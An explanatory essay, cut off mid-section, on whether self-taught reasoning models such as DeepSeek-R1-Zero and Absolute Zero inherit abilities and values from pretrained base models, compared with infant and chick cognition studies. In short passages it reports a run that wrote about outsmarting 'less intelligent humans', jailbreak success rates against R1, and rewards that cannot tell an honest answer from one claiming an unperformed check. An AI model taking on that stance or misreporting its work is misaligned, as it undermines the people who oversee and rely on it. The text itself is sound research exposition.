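# What values a supposedly from-scratch reasoner inherits from its pretrained base model

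## What does "from scratch" mean when a reasoner starts from a pretrained model?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives an answer. Developers train many such models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers give some of these models no examples of how to reason during that training, and people often call those models self-taught, or trained from scratch. But nearly all of them start as a base model, a network that has already learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing, most of it human. Their abilities, habits and values could come from the base model, the reinforcement learning, or both.

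"From scratch" had a stricter meaning for game-playing programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented DeepMind's program AlphaZero. Given a board position, its neural network assigned a probability to each move and predicted the result. The network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, started at random values. AlphaZero then played against itself. Each finished game received a score of −1, 0 or +1 under the rules, and training adjusted the parameters to predict those scores better and to favour the moves that a look-ahead search had picked out. Training used no human games. Within four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess program, and it lost none of the 100 games in their match.

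Even AlphaZero did not start entirely from scratch, because people had designed its networks. *Learning to Play* (2026) suggests that the structure of these networks may itself contain some general element of learning, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a similar name but a very different starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 training steps in which the model attempted each problem 16 times and an automatic check scored the attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), had itself started from random parameters and been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English and Chinese text. Pretraining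 took 2.66 million GPU hours, and extending the length of text the base model could handle took another 119,000. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero took about 101,000. These figures show how much training came before the reinforcement learning, though they are a poor measure of influence, since a short stage can change a model sharply.

R1-Zero could hardly have learned without its pretrained base model. Two chess programs making random legal moves will sometimes reach checkmate, so even they get wins and losses to learn from. A language model picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would produce a particular five-token string about once in 3 × 10^25 tries, and would almost never earn a reward for a competition problem. A weak base model can fail too. DeepSeek first tried the method on two smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and got no meaningful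 improvement on AIME; their answers grew longer and more repetitive. It saw gains with base models of 32 billion parameters and up.

### What "zero" leaves out

In AlphaZero, "zero" meant no human games and no knowledge of chess beyond its rules. In R1-Zero, it means that DeepSeek skipped the usual step of giving the model worked answers to imitate. People still collected tens of thousands of problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic, along with the reference answers or test cases needed to mark the model's answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use "zero" to mean that people don't supply the problems or reference answers either. Their Absolute Zero Reasoner sets its own coding problems, though it too starts from a pretrained language model.

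| System | Starting parameters | Examples to imitate after the start | Who sets the tasks | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random | None | The program, by playing itself | The rules of the game |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | People | Reference answers and test cases |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | A pretrained language model | None | The model | A program that runs code |

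*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes R1-Zero as the product of reinforcement learning from "an untrained base model", which is true only if "untrained" means not yet fine-tuned. The same passage calls this a "cold-start approach", but DeepSeek uses "cold-start" to describe the worked examples that R1-Zero went without.

DeepSeek also describes its model's reasoning in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model as exploring reasoning patterns "independent of human priors". In another, it says the base model could produce plausible candidate solutions because it had been trained on so much written reasoning, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. The failures with smaller models fit the second description much better.

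### From random weights to a reasoning model

Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The finished string is a sampled answer, and a second sample for the same question will usually differ. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, of which DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and researchers can compare successive checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared.

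Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller, selected body of data, often mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The base model is the checkpoint at the end of both stages.

In most recipes, the next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. This can visibly change the model's style. For R1, the fuller model that DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, annotators rewrote samples of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational voice, and a language model then produced more in the same style. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek warns that this vivid first-person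 reasoning reflects the company's own engineering and may lead users to trust it more than they should.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) involves no model answers. The model samples several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one and returns a number, the reward. Training then makes the better-scoring attempts more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set this out formally by treating each token as an action. For a problem x and an answer y that is H tokens long, a reward for the outcome alone is

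r_t = 0 for every t < H, and r_H = R(x, y).

The model receives no reward until it has generated the last token. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of a score for a correct final answer and a score for placing the working between prescribed tags. By the end of the run, a response could be 65,536 tokens long and still receive only that one number.

Zero-RL is RLVR applied to a base model without SFT first. "Learning loop" is a broader term for any repeated cycle of attempts, rewards and updates after pretraining, including cycles in which the model sets its own problems.

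### What a base model may already contain

Some of what a reasoner seems to inherit from human writing may have come from another AI system, because the web text used to train its base model can include chatbot answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base as plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose. But DeepSeek found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and acknowledges that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. The base model could also have picked up the way those models decline requests and hedge, which is partly a result of OpenAI's fine-tuning.

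Other developers put such material in deliberately. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints from every stage. Pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The mid-training mix includes question-answer pairs from an existing supervised fine-tuning collection and "thinking traces", long written-out solutions, some of them generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. One set of traces targets skills such as evaluating one's own work and backtracking. In a trial that held the total number of tokens fixed, including these pairs and traces raised the base model's mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, before any fine-tuning.

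Ettinger and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning directly on the finished base model and named the results Olmo 3 RL-Zero. The "zero" is correct by the usual convention, because there was no supervised fine-tuning in between. But the base had already been trained on step-by-step reasoning from other AI systems, included partly to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 is unusual only in that outsiders can look this up. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open work on RLVR had until then used models whose developers do not disclose their pretraining or mid-training data. An experimenter who sees self-checking emerge in one of those models cannot tell whether the base had already been trained on examples of it.

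To avoid leaked traces from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek started from Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and so could not have trained on o1's output. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B. This is decent evidence that zero-RL does not depend on those traces, but it does not rule out dependence on worked solutions written by people.

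### Ability, habit and value

At least three different things could pass from a base model to the reasoner built on it, and researchers measure them in different ways.

An ability is something a model can do, such as solving a competition problem. The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. For AIME, DeepSeek estimated it by sampling 64 answers to each problem and averaging. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 90.0% at pass@64, so it could solve some problems, but not reliably.

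Habits, meaning recurring ways of working such as going back over a step before moving on, are hard to count. DeepSeek had three experts agree on a list of ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that R1-Zero used them five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. This tally is only a rough guide, because the list also includes "but" and "however", which often appear in writing where no one is checking anything. R1-Zero's answers also became much longer during training, which could account for part of the rise.

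A value is a preference about outcomes or conduct that a model shows consistently across prompts and contexts. For example, a model might refuse to help someone make explosives however the request is phrased. Measuring this takes many prompts and a way to judge the replies. In DeepSeek's safety tests of R1, a language model classified replies as safe, unsafe or rejected. Without the external filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, 25.2% of R1's replies to the original test questions were unsafe. The figure rose to 85.9% when testers wrapped the questions in jailbreak prompts, which are instructions designed to get past a model's refusals. For DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, it rose from 17.6% to 36.4%. A reluctance that disappears when the wording changes is barely a value by this definition. Since the two models share a base, their later training must account for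 at least some of the difference between their results.

Evidence about one of the three does not settle the other two. R1-Zero scored higher than its base on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (68.9 against 64.4), but lower on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about the form of its answer (46.6 against 58.6). The mathematics and knowledge scores alone would not have revealed this apparent decline in its readiness to follow instructions.

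The gap in the evidence is even wider for values, because R1-Zero's reward depends on the answer and its format. If two solutions to the same problem are in the right format and end in the right number, they earn the same reward, even if one admits that a step was a guess and the other claims a check that never took place. The reward provides no direct information about honesty, which requests to refuse, or whether a model should seek influence beyond its task. For R1, DeepSeek trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses.

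A self-taught reasoner's values need not come from its base model, since reinforcement learning can alter behaviour that nobody meant to reward. Nor does a likeness to human conduct prove descent from human text. AlphaZero is the clearest example. Silver and colleagues found that it had discovered all 12 of the openings most popular among human players in an online chess database, and played each frequently during training, without having seen a human game. Good openings follow from the rules of chess, so any strong player can find them. A reasoner may likewise learn to check its working because this helps it get sums right. It is much less obvious that training for correct answers would produce a reluctance to deceive, and the base model, unlike AlphaZero's random network, has already been trained on a great deal of text about deception.

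## How does a self-play reasoner train, and where does its base model enter?

The Absolute Zero Reasoner learns by writing short Python programs and answering questions about them. A single network writes tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. Zhao and colleagues published its prompts, rewards and settings and ran the same training on several base models, so we can trace the base model's contribution step by step.

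Each task comes from a triplet of a program, an input, and the resulting output. Suppose the program sorts a list and adds the two smallest numbers. For the input [5, 1, 3], the output is 4. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and must predict the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and must find an input that would produce that output. The original list would work, but so would [2, 2, 9]. In an induction task, it sees several inputs with their outputs, along with a short message about the program, and must write a program that behaves the same way.

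### One full cycle

The tasks go into a buffer, which starts with a single triplet built on the identity function, a function that returns its input. Zhao and colleagues prompt the base model to write more programs and inputs, then run them and keep the valid ones until there are 256. The weights do not change during this stage, so the seed tasks come entirely from the unmodified base model. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have produced seed tasks without the identity function too.

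The training cycle itself begins when the model proposes a task. For deduction and abduction, the model sees six triplets from the buffer and is prompted to write a program and input that differ from them. For induction, it receives a program already in the buffer and writes new inputs and the message for it.

Python then runs the program. If the program crashes, returns nothing or uses a forbidden package, the software discards the task. It also runs each program twice and discards any whose outputs differ. For the rest, Python's output becomes the answer key, so no person or model has to supply one.

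Next the solver attempts the task, and Python checks the result. For abduction, Python runs the program on the solver's input and compares outputs. An induction answer must also work on pairs the solver never saw, so a program that merely lists the visible examples will fail.

A correct answer earns the solver 1 and a wrong one 0. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

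r_propose = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r_propose = 1 − s otherwise.

To estimate s, the model attempts each task eight times. If two attempts succeed, s is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward would be 0.875 for one success, 0.125 for seven, and zero for none or eight. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A further rule lowers the reward to −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and to −1 for a badly formatted one.

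The last step in each cycle is to update the model's weights. Training subtracts from each reward the average for the same role and type of task, which makes six averages in all, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. As in RLVR generally, the update then makes higher-scoring responses more probable. Both roles share the same weights, so training the model to set puzzles also changes how it solves them. Absolute Zero omits the KL penalty used in many recipes, a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of its starting model. The full cycle runs 500 times.

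### Where the base model enters

The base model generates the seed tasks, influences what kinds of tasks are proposed later, supplies the language used in the reasoning, and determines the solver's initial skill.

The seeds seem to matter less than one might expect. In one variation, Zhao and colleagues filled the initial buffer with programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Coding scores started higher than with the model's own seeds but levelled off at roughly the same point. Mathematics scores ended lower, perhaps because a model learns better from material close to what it would write itself.

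The model's taste in later tasks is harder to trace to a source, since both the prompt and the base model influence it. The model proposed string manipulations, dynamic programming problems and calculating a triangle's area with Heron's formula. The designers suggested dynamic programming in the prompt, so that choice is partly theirs. They did not mention Heron's formula, which the model almost certainly knew from pretraining.

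An ablation gives some idea of how much of the proposer's skill came from the base model. Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, giving the proposer no reward. This raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Training the solver alone therefore produced four-fifths of the full gain. The two roles share weights, so the solver's training may have improved the proposals indirectly, but the base model could evidently write useful problems when prompted. Removing the six example triplets did more damage, cutting the mathematics score from 38.4 to 33.1.

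The language of the reasoning comes from pretraining almost by default, because the rewards cover only the answer and its format. In one published sample, a model working through an English task switched to Chinese for a single remark about avoiding repeated and reversed pairs. It could not have learned Chinese from Python's feedback. Pretrained language also helps the self-play loop work. When Zhao and colleagues removed the comments from proposed programs, expecting this to make the tasks harder, performance fell significantly. They suggest that the comments had carried hints from proposer to solver, which work only because the network can already read them.

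The solver's starting skill determines which tasks can bring the proposer a reward. If the solver fails a task in all eight attempts, the proposer gets no reward for it, even if a stronger model might have learned from it. A weak base model therefore has fewer tasks to learn from, and its proposals are more likely to crash.

The reasoner inherits values through the same weights, but the rewards do not test them, as with R1-Zero. The training objective also has no KL penalty, so nothing in it explicitly keeps the reasoner's behaviour close to the base model's. One run based on Meta's Llama model produced a passage about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues flag as a safety concern.

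### What the designers supply

"Zero data" training still involves much human design. People chose Python, the three task types, the rewards and the rule that programs must behave the same way when run twice. They also banned 15 modules, including those for random numbers, dates and launching other programs.

The prompts are long and prescriptive. They request "deep algorithmic reasoning", describe the task as an IQ test for a "test subject", and suggest trees, heaps, recursion and backtracking as material. Zhao and colleagues observed that the proposed programs became more complex during training. The reward did not measure complexity, but the prompts had called for it from the start.

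The answer format, borrowed from DeepSeek, introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before replying. This prompt may slightly influence the reasoner's conduct as well as its style, because a base model without fine-tuning can only have learned how an assistant behaves from its pretraining text, which may include chatbot transcripts.

The execution check is essential. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and checks on a Python task modelled on Absolute Zero, then repeated the tests in an artificial language with 15 operators. Without the check on proposed tasks, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward design. The repeat in the artificial language makes it unlikely that a quirk of Python caused the collapse. Even if a base model can write plausible tasks, something outside it has to reject the bad ones.

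### The same loop on different base models

Zhao and colleagues kept their training settings fixed and changed the base model. The overall score in the table is the mean of two averages, one over three coding benchmarks and one over six mathematics benchmarks. The averages for the plain 14-billion-parameter model are calculated from its individual benchmark scores.

| Base model | Mathematics, before and after | Overall, before and after | Overall gain |
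|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |

After self-play, Llama still scored far below even the untrained Qwen models. The self-made tasks don't explain this gap, because SimpleRL-Zoo, a zero-RL recipe that uses 8,500 mathematics problems collected by people, took Llama only to 20.5 and Qwen2.5-7B to 46.3. Scores differed by at most 1.3 points depending on whether people or the model supplied the problems, but by more than 25 points between these two base models.

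The 7-billion-parameter Coder model, which Alibaba specialised for programming, began behind the plain model in mathematics, 23.9 against 27.5, but finished ahead, 39.1 against 38.4. That final lead is small, since one more correct answer on a 30-problem AIME paper would add almost 0.6 to the average. But the same reversal occurred at 14 billion parameters, where the Coder model started more than 8 points behind and finished about 1 ahead. Zhao and colleagues conclude that coding skill increases how much self-play can improve reasoning in general.

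They also report that stronger bases gain more. This is true if strength means size, but starting scores predict the gains poorly. The 7B and 14B Coder models started at 40.2 and 40.1, yet the larger one gained 3 points more. It must have had something useful that the benchmarks did not measure before training, such as mathematical knowledge it rarely used or a greater capacity to learn. The table does not show which.

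The self-play loop makes a difference too. AceCoder, a reinforcement learning project, trained the same 7B Coder base on 22,000 curated coding problems. Its two versions gained 3.6 and 4.6 points in mathematics, compared with 15.2 for Absolute Zero. This comparison is fairer than the headline one, which sets Absolute Zero's gains against an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on expert coding data. Most of those models started from an instruction-tuned Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had much less room to improve.

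Not every score improved. The plain 14B model fell from 78.0 to 70.7 on HumanEval+, a test of writing short programs, after training only on code.

### Later self-play reasoners

The most influential change to the recipe was to drop Python. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one base model and trained them separately: a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver attempts each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If s is now the share of attempts that agree with the majority, the Challenger's reward is

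1 − 2|s − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn the full 1, and eight earn 0.4. Only questions with three to seven matching answers go on to train the Solver. R-Zero also includes a modest KL penalty.

Majority voting adds a fifth entry point for the base model, because the answer the model gives most often now counts as correct. If six out of ten attempts reach the same wrong answer, the loop rewards that answer. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, Huang and colleagues found that 79% of the voted answers were right after the first round of training and 63% after the third. Running Python would catch such errors in a coding task, but it cannot check a word problem whose answer nobody has worked out.

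The loop also broke down if it ran for too long. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and dropped sharply in the fourth. When Huang and colleagues made a single network play both roles, as Absolute Zero does, it peaked after the first round, and its voted answers were less accurate from the start. They suspect that a model judging its own questions is overconfident. Wrong labels can't fully explain the breakdown, because the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%.

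Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on four base models, which provides an outside check on the pattern in Zhao's results. Both methods improved the two Qwen models more than the two OctoThinker models, which descend from Llama but have had further pretraining. R-Zero raised the mathematics average of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.9 and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 48.6 to 53.7, but the OctoThinker models gained only 2.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 2.1 at 8 billion. With Absolute Zero, each Qwen model gained about 4 points and each OctoThinker model less than 1.

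R-Zero's Challenger was already fairly useful before training, when it was just the base model. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, its questions at that stage produced about two-thirds of R-Zero's gain. On the 4-billion-parameter version they produced one-third, so the four-fifths of the gain that remained in Absolute Zero's ablation may not be typical.

Other systems kept a check outside the model but used something other than Python. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver start from the same base model and work with a search engine. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes and solves optimisation problems, and specialist software executes the solutions. *SPIRAL* (2025) is closer to AlphaZero because the model plays tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, and the rules determine the winner.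 Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks, several of them in mathematics. Tic-tac-toe doesn't teach algebra, so the base model must already have had the knowledge behind those answers, even if the games improved how the model used it.

Some successors have reintroduced human material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human tasks into the Solver's training. It also describes SPICE, which builds its questions from a large collection of documents. But *Questioning the Questions* (October 2026) still describes the common framework for self-taught mathematics as two models with the same initial weights.

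### Starting from random weights

Pretrained models are standard in this work. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) names only one exception in its review of earlier self-play research, a system called Minimo. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, which was built on a randomly initialised network. Starting from only the axioms, Minimo invents conjectures in a formal mathematical language and searches for their proofs.

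A network with random weights would normally write gibberish. Poesia and colleagues avoided this in Minimo with software that, at each token, permits only continuations that could form a valid mathematical statement. Fewer than 10% of attempts failed to produce one within the length limit. The proof search also chooses from a finite set of legal steps, and when it fails, the software relabels what it did reach as a proof of some other statement. Minimo improved in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, and it got better at proving textbook theorems it had not trained on. Its hand-built grammar makes valid proposals likely, as the base model's knowledge of Python does in Absolute Zero.

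Cowsik and colleagues went further, starting with two randomly initialized networks and no mathematical axioms. A generator writes programs in a minimal language in which every string of instructions runs, and a learner predicts the bytes that the programs output. The generator earns a reward when a program would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. This steers the generator away from random noise, which is hard to predict but from which the learner can learn nothing. By round 512, the generator had written programs for the Fibonacci sequence and for quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which appeared among 164 million randomly drawn programs.

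The learner also became better at predicting English text, images, music and speech without training on any of them, although the researchers did use some text and DNA data to choose the training settings. It could infer from a few examples that a task was to add numbers or reverse a string. These models are small, with fewer than 25 million parameters, and they predict bytes rather than answer questions. But the results show that some of what pretraining normally provides, such as the ability to recognize repetition and nested structure, does not have to come from human writing.

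Cowsik and colleagues distinguish this universal structure from contingent information, meaning facts about a particular world, which no amount of this kind of self-play can recover. English is contingent, and human ideas about honesty and harm presumably are too. A reasoner trained only this way would inherit no human values.

Larger attempts at learning without imitation may be on the way. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that a $5 billion start-up whose founders include AlphaZero's David Silver aims to build superintelligence using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Using those methods would not rule out starting from human data, since AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned from human games.

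## How can what a learner starts with be separated from what it learns?

Developmental psychologists have worked on a version of this problem for decades. A five-month-old baby has some grasp of how objects and people behave, but it has also watched them for five months, so its behaviour alone can't show how much of that grasp came from experience. To find out, psychologists control what young animals see, or give the same experience to learners that started out different. Both methods have close parallels in research on language models.

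### Core knowledge in infants

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, argues that infants start life with at least six specialised systems for understanding the world, which she calls core knowledge. They cover objects, agents (anything that moves by itself to reach a goal), number, places, geometry and social beings. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, counts a system as innate if it already works the first time the infant gets usable information about the things it covers.

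Core knowledge is abstract and has surprising gaps. Infants expect an object to move along a continuous path and not to pass through other objects, but they are poor at using an object's appearance to keep track of it. In one experiment, 10-month-olds watched a toy duck and a child's shoe appear in turn from opposite sides of a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants did not look longer at a single object than at two.

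Babies can't describe what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. The experimenter repeats an event until the infant's attention drops, then shows something new. A longer look suggests that the infant has noticed a bigger change. Spelke and Philip Kellman used this method with four-month-olds. They showed the infants a rod with its middle hidden behind a block, then removed the block to reveal either a whole rod or two short pieces separated by a gap. When the rod had been still, the infants looked equally long at either one. When its visible ends had moved back and forth together, they looked longer at the two pieces, apparently because they had taken the rod to be one object.

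Similar experiments test other kinds of core knowledge. Newborns who hear a run of syllables look longer at a picture with a matching number of items when the numbers are 4 and 12, but not when they are 4 and 8. By six months, infants can tell apart numbers that differ by a factor of two. In a test of knowledge about agents, three-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier to touch an object, which lit up. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the person still took the roundabout route, as though they expected an efficient reach.

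The evidence about places comes from older children. Disoriented 18-month-olds in a rectangular room use the room's shape to search for a hidden toy and ignore a brightly coloured wall. Rats make the same mistake. Children of that age have had plenty of time to learn, so the case for an inherited system rests more on their similarity to rats than on their age.

Looking times are hard to interpret. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds and how to study them* reviews a decade of work by ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments across many laboratories. In it, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) note that a long look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that most tasks can't distinguish these. Responding to similar criticism, Spelke says that studies of reaching and of animals that can walk soon after birth also support the findings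 about objects. This is a good answer for objects, but a weaker one for infants' views of other people, where much of the evidence still comes from looking.

### Controlled rearing of newborn chicks

*Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that can fend for themselves soon after birth or hatching, notes that a skill found in a baby a few months old could be innate or learned very early. Chicks help researchers tell which, because they can walk on their first day and researchers can control everything they see from hatching. A chick also becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it meets and tries to stay near it, so researchers can easily find out where it thinks the object is by watching where it goes.

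Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched eight chicks in darkness and kept each in a chamber with a single virtual object on its walls. For four days, nothing blocked the object from view. Then two virtual screens appeared and the object moved behind one. In the first minute afterwards, all eight chicks spent more time by the screen hiding the object. In a harder test, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it back out of sight, and seven of the eight chicks still favoured the correct screen. With more than 700 trials per chick, these preferences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

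In a second experiment, Wood and colleagues tried to teach chicks something false. Four chicks saw an object that went behind a screen and always came back from behind the same one. Four others saw an object that disappeared behind one screen and always came back from behind another. Both patterns were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of examples. All eight chicks still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared.

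Wood and colleagues conclude that chicks' belief in lasting objects can withstand contrary evidence. But a chick that simply headed for the place where it last saw the object would have behaved the same way. The harder test in the first experiment helps to exclude that explanation, but the second experiment did not include that test. The resistance also has limits, since chicks in other studies became worse at finding hidden objects after watching objects jump about in plain view.

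Even a chick hatched in darkness has had some input. Before birds and mammals open their eyes, waves of activity sweep across the retina. These waves hold together and move along continuous paths, as objects do, so they could train the visual system before it receives any light. A skill can therefore be present at hatching and still depend on something like training on data the brain generated itself.

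Recognising objects depends heavily on experience. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports three experiments in which some chicks grew up with a virtual object with solid-looking surfaces and others with a line drawing of it. Only the chicks that saw surfaces learned to recognise their object.

Nativists hold that newborns need rich innate structure because their early experience is too poor to learn much from. Empiricists reply that this experience is better training data than it looks. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this reply in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. They used data from 35 chicks that had each seen one object, rotating through only 60 degrees, and could later recognise it from 11 new ranges of viewpoints. They built a virtual copy of the chamber,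 recorded 10,000 images from an agent moving through it, and trained neural networks with random starting weights on those images alone. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints. Those that used closeness in time as a teaching signal succeeded and failed on much the same views as the chicks.

This weakens the argument that chicks must start with knowledge of objects because they see so little, but it doesn't show that chicks learn as the networks do. Pandey and colleagues measured recognition by training a classifier on labelled test images, and chicks don't receive labels. The experiment also concerned recognising an object in view, so it doesn't affect the evidence about hidden objects.

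### Do infants start with a preference for helpers?

The best-known evidence for early values is Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom's *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Infants watched a shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred a helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a hinderer.

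Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin and used animated videos, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) reported the largest attempt, a ManyBabies study, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and could use data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. In the hill-climbing scene, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a comparison scene where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance.

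That makes the original 93% very hard to accept as an estimate of how most infants respond. Other methods might still reveal a preference. McMillan and colleagues say the null result could be due to the infants, the particular procedure or some effect of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, did find that infants looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. They used a different scene, in which one puppet returns a lost ball and another takes it away, and tested 141 infants over video calls in three experiments. The results were mixed when a puppet acted out of character once after four consistent acts, and the preference disappeared when the inconsistent act came first. Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses in which the overall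 preference holds despite the failed replications, although one dates from 2018, well before the ManyBabies result.

Even a firm preference at 11 months would not show that infants start with it, and it might not be a moral preference. Spelke suggests that infants may look at the helper because it ended a series of failures and made something new happen. She suspects that moral evaluation is learned, partly because it depends on intentions. The same push up a hill is kind if you want the person to reach the top, but not if you want them out of your way. The evidence that infants start with knowledge of objects is therefore much better than the evidence that they start with values.

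### Inductive bias

Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 8. One rule doubles each number to get the next, and another adds 2, then 4, then 6. Both fit the data, but doubling predicts that 16 comes next and the other rule predicts 14. Inductive bias is whatever makes the learner prefer one rule to the other.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this precise:

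P(rule | data) ∝ P(rule) × P(data | rule).

The left side is the learner's confidence in a rule after seeing the data. It is proportional to the learner's earlier confidence multiplied by how strongly the rule predicted the data. Both rules predict 2, 4, 8 with certainty, so the last term is 1 for each, and a learner that started out four times as confident in doubling as in the other rule remains so. If the next number is 14, doubling is wrong, and the learner should switch to the other rule however much it favoured doubling, unless it initially gave the other rule a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

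Wood and colleagues describe two signs of an inductive bias. It leads a learner to conclusions that go beyond its data, and it limits what the learner can learn. Even a mild preference can produce the first sign. To find out whether a preference also limits learning, an experimenter has to supply evidence against it, as they did with the object that came back in the wrong place. Likewise, a base model's tendency may survive a learning loop only because the loop never rewarded anything else, so its survival doesn't show that it would persist if the loop rewarded the opposite.

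Two rules of behavior can fit the same training data equally well. Suppose developers train a model on questions where the user suggests an answer and the suggestion is always right. "Give the correct answer" and "agree with the user" would earn identical rewards. What the model does when a user is wrong depends on its inductive bias. Pretraining supplies some of that bias, and the network's architecture and the training algorithm supply the rest.

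### Removing a prior and installing one

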